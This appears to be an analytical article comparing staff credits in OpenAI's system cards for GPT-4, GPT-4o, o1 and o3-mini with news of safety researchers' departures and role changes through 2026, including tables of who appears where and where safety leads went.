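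### Credited after leaving

In the GPT-4o card of August 2024, OpenAI (2024) listed Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike under "Additional Leadership", although both had left in May. Sutskever had been chief scientist, and the two had led the Superalignment team together. Leike resigned a couple of days after Sutskever and gave his reasons on X, writing that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its priorities for some time (Fortune, 2024). Sam Altman, the CEO, agreed that OpenAI had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it.

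Both names probably stayed in the credits because the two men still worked at OpenAI while it was building GPT-4o. The company launched the model on 13 May, the day before Sutskever announced his exit, and published the card almost three months later.

In late August, Fortune named eight more researchers who had left OpenAI after working on the safety of future, more powerful AI. The GPT-4o card also credits four of them: Jonathan Uesato and Todor Markov as core contributors to safety, John Schulman under "Additional Leadership", and Jan Hendrik Kirchner as a co-author of the blog post. Some of the four may still have been at OpenAI when the card came out, since that was less than three weeks before the article.

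OpenAI did the same with o1. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and two research executives, Bob McGrew and Barret Zoph, announced on 25 September 2024 that they were leaving, but the December card lists all three under "Executive Leadership". They were still in their posts on 12 September, when OpenAI released the first o1 models, so again the credits seem to cover work people did before they left. The clearest case is Sutskever, whom OpenAI named as a "Foundational Contributor" to o1 almost seven months after he left.

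Crediting people who left before a card was published is reasonable, and most readers would probably think it unfair to remove their names because they had changed jobs. But it makes the lists a poor guide to who was on staff at publication.

### The asterisk

Among the system cards from GPT-4 to o3-mini, only the o1 cards mark people who had left OpenAI. An asterisk in the list of people OpenAI thanked "Indicates work done formerly at OpenAI". In September 2024, OpenAI marked two people, Uesato and Neil Chowdhury. In December it marked five, adding Lilian Weng, Mianna Chen and Fred von Lohmann.

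The September card lists the three who left later, Weng, Chen and von Lohmann, without an asterisk, so they probably left between the dates of the two cards, 12 September and 5 December.

However, OpenAI used the asterisk only in the thank-you list, and four of the five people also appear elsewhere in the December card without one. Weng, who had run Safety Systems, is unmarked under both "Safety Leadership" and "Supporting Leadership". Uesato and Chowdhury are unmarked among the Preparedness evaluators, as is Chen among the programme managers. Anyone who read only the role credits would conclude that Weng was still one of OpenAI's senior safety managers, because her departure is marked only further down the same page.

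Murati, McGrew and Zoph have no asterisk because they aren't in the thank-you list. The web page of o1 credits omits that list, so it has no asterisks. An asterisk is therefore good evidence that someone had left, but a missing one is little evidence that they had stayed.

### Adler, Campbell and Brundage

OpenAI dropped other names from one card to the next. The clearest example is the list of "Preparedness Collaborators" in the o1 and o3-mini cards, which had 14 names in September 2024 and 17 in December. The o3-mini card of January 2025 repeated the December list in the same order, but without Rosie Campbell and Steven Adler.

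Adler and Campbell had both left by then. Adler wrote on X in January 2025 that he had left in mid-November. Campbell resigned in late 2024 after almost three and a half years and posted her message to colleagues on her Substack. Futurism used a line from it as a title, *I've been unsettled by some of the shifts over the last year*. According to PC Gamer's *Shifting corporate priorities, Superalignment, and safeguarding humanity*, her specific reasons were the departure of Miles Brundage, with whom she had worked on AI governance, and the end of the AGI Readiness team he had led. That team worked on how OpenAI and society should prepare for highly capable AI.

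Adler and Campbell were already listed under "Preparedness Collaborators" in September, when both still worked at OpenAI, so the heading was not only for former staff.

OpenAI was still using Adler and Campbell's work when it dropped them from the list of collaborators. The references in the o1 card credit both with helping to create two tests of manipulation. In MakeMePay, a model plays a con artist and tries to get another model to hand over money, and in MakeMeSay it tries to trick the other model into saying a secret codeword. OpenAI ran both tests on o3-mini too, and its card cites Adler and Campbell for them. Three of their co-authors, Dane Sherburn, Oliver Jaffe and James Aung, stayed on the list of collaborators, which suggests that OpenAI had edited it to reflect who still worked there. It did not do this for the executives in the o1 card.

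Brundage is listed under "Additional Leadership" for GPT-4o but is missing from the December o1 card, and his departure doesn't clearly explain the change. *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024) reported that he announced he was leaving on 23 October 2024, between the two cards. Brundage wrote on his Substack that AI would probably not be as safe and beneficial as it could be unless people made "a concerted effort", and that he could be more effective outside the company. OpenAI said that it supported his decision.

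But Brundage is also missing from the September o1 card, which came out about six weeks before he announced he was leaving. That card has no leadership heading, so the comparison isn't exact, but it does thank Weng and Aleksander Mądry, who were also on the GPT-4o leadership list. OpenAI kept Murati, McGrew and Zoph in the December card after they announced their exits. The simplest explanation is that Brundage was working on policy for the company and for society, and had little to do with o1.

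### What became of the 42 people behind the GPT-4 card

In March 2023, OpenAI credited 42 people with "System card & broader impacts analysis" for GPT-4. The number of them who appear in later safety credits is a rough measure of how many stayed in that work.

The count below includes anyone in a safety, preparedness or red-teaming group, at any level. It leaves out thank-you lists and the headings for collaborators and general leadership. It also counts "Steph Lin" in the o1 card and Stephanie Lin in the GPT-4 credits as the same person; if they are not, the o1 figure is ten. Matching by surname alone would confuse Reimar Leike, who worked on GPT-4o and o1, with Jan Leike.

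| Credits | Of the 42, in safety groups | Names | Of the 42, anywhere in the credits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 11 | Agarwal, Ahmad, Heidecke, Huizinga, Lampe, Markov, Parish, Vallone, Wainwright, Weng, Zhang | 14 |
| o1, December 2024 | 11 | Agarwal, Ahmad, Heidecke, Huizinga, Lampe, Lin, Parish, Vallone, Weng, Xiao, Zhang | 15 |
| o3-mini, January 2025 | 5 | Agarwal, Ahmad, Lampe, Parish, Vallone | 7 |

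Most of the fall from 11 to 5 within two months probably wasn't due to people leaving OpenAI. OpenAI listed 60 safety staff for o1 and only 36 for o3-mini, a smaller model. The GPT-4 group's share of the listed safety staff fell much more gradually, from 24% for GPT-4o to 18% for o1 and 14% for o3-mini. Six people account for the drop between o1 and o3-mini. Weng had left OpenAI, Johannes Heidecke had moved to a general "Leadership" heading, and Kai Xiao contributed to GPT-5 later that year. The credits don't show what happened to Joost Huizinga, Stephanie Lin and Chong Zhang.

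The GPT-4o and o1 safety groups each have eleven people, but some of the members differ. The o1 group adds Lin and Xiao and no longer includes Markov and Carroll Wainwright. Fortune's report confirms that Markov had left.

Xiao's case best shows that someone missing from the credits has not necessarily left OpenAI. He co-led safety evaluations for GPT-4, appears nowhere in the GPT-4o credits, and was credited four months later as one of the eight "o1 Safety Leads". In the meantime, he was probably doing safety research that went into o1. The o1 card cites a 2024 paper he wrote with Weng, Heidecke, Eric Wallace and two others on training a model to prioritize some instructions over others. OpenAI used the method in o1 so that the model would follow the company's instructions over developers' instructions, and developers' over users'.

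He is not the only one. Twenty-four of the 42 appear nowhere in the credits for GPT-4o, o1 or o3-mini, not even in a thank-you list. Two of them, Pamela Mishkin and Derek Chen, are on the GPT-5 author list of August 2025, after more than two years without a mention in those credits. Many of the other 22 may well have left, but confirming that requires a statement from the person or a news report.

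### Heads of Preparedness

Some of the most important changes were moves within OpenAI, which the credits record even less well than departures. At least three people have headed the Preparedness team, and each stayed at the company after leaving the role.

When Mądry moved to AI reasoning in July 2024, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela and Weng were to take over. Weng had left by December, and Quiñonero Candela became known as the head of the team. The o1 credits list all three under "Safety Leadership", without indicating that Mądry had changed jobs or that Weng had left.

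Quiñonero Candela gave up the role in about March 2025. In a LinkedIn post that Obsolete quoted in April, he said he had become an intern and joined a team working on healthcare uses of AI. He had been a manager since 2009 and wanted to go back to building things himself. Asked about the change, OpenAI said he had been closely involved in preparing the new version of the Preparedness Framework. He began running the company's recruiting in July 2025, which may be why he isn't on the GPT-5 list.

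For most of the following year, OpenAI had no publicly known head of Preparedness. The vacancy drew attention in late 2025 for its unusually high pay, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Recruits Anthropic AI Safety Veteran Amid Senior Staff Departures*. In February 2026 the company gave the job to Dylan Scandinaro, who had worked on AI safety at its rival Anthropic. The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety* quoted Altman calling him "by far the best candidate". Scandinaro wrote that advanced AI carried "risks of extreme and even irrecoverable harm".

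He held the post for about five months. In August 2026, *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (Dent, 2026) and other articles repeated a *Financial Times* report that the team no longer existed. OpenAI denied it, but its statement to The Next Web did not name a new head of Preparedness. Scandinaro stayed at OpenAI to work on the implications of self-improving AI.

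So the team may still exist, but nobody has publicly held the title of head since July 2026.

### Where the safety leads are now

Heidecke, the "Safety lead" for GPT-4o, left in July 2026 for reasons that are not public. In *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, Chen (2026) reported that one executive would now be in charge of both research and safety. That executive is Mia Glaese, and Saachi Jain became interim head of Safety Systems under her. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff in a memo that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. The Next Web also reported critics' view that a safety team inside research has less power to delay or block a product.

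Both women have titles in the earlier credits, which in this instance were a fairly good guide to who would later run safety.

| Person | Safety credit | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike | Alignment co-lead, GPT-4 | Joined Anthropic in May 2024 |
| Lilian Weng | Safety Leadership, o1 | Joined Thinking Machines, Murati's start-up, after leaving OpenAI in late 2024 |
| Johannes Heidecke | Safety lead, GPT-4o | Left OpenAI in July 2026 |
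| Saachi Jain | Audio safety lead, GPT-4o; safety lead, o1 | Head of safety at OpenAI, August 2026 |
| Mia Glaese | Safety Leadership, o1 | Vice-president of research and safety at OpenAI, July 2026 |
| Aleksander Mądry | Safety Leadership, o1 | Moved to AI reasoning at OpenAI in July 2024; on the GPT-5 list, August 2025 |
| Joaquin Quiñonero Candela | Safety Leadership, o1 | Head of recruiting at OpenAI from July 2025 |

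Sutskever, who had no safety title in the credits but co-led Superalignment, founded the company Safe Superintelligence in June 2024. Joshua Achiam, a core contributor to safety on GPT-4o, later led the Mission Alignment team. OpenAI disbanded the team in February 2026 and made him "chief futurist", and he had left by August.

Most of the other people with safety titles, including Sandhini Agarwal and Tejal Patwardhan, last appear in these credits in the GPT-5 list, which is more than a year old. OpenAI credited Sutskever and Murati after they had left, so being on that list doesn't prove that someone still worked there in August 2025.

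### David Robinson, who had no title

David Robinson's departure revealed more about who prepares the cards than any of the credits had. He resigned from OpenAI in October 2026 and explained why in an essay for *The Atlantic*. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) described him as the person who wrote the safety reports for 12 launches. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, wrote that Robinson had led transparency work on the safety team.

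The credits give almost no sign of Robinson's role. He is one of 55 people under "System Card Contributions" for GPT-4o, and OpenAI thanked him in both o1 cards, each time in a list of more than 60 names. He has no title in any of them, isn't in a safety group for either model, and is missing from the o3-mini credits, perhaps because he had less to do with that card. The account of his role comes largely from him, and the news reports don't specify which 12 launches he meant. It is still plausible, because for GPT-4o and o1 OpenAI listed work on the card separately from the safety work and named no lead for the card work.

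Robinson objected to OpenAI's culture rather than any particular rule, arguing that the company moves from launch to launch with too little room for care and that AI companies should work more like nuclear plants. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quoted his objection to fixing problems as they appear, which he wrote "guarantees periodic failures". OpenAI replied that it continues to improve its safety measures.

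He also wrote that after three and a half years he was "among the longest-tenured employees at the company". That would mean he joined around the spring of 2023, about when GPT-4 came out, and that few of the people credited on GPT-4 still work there.
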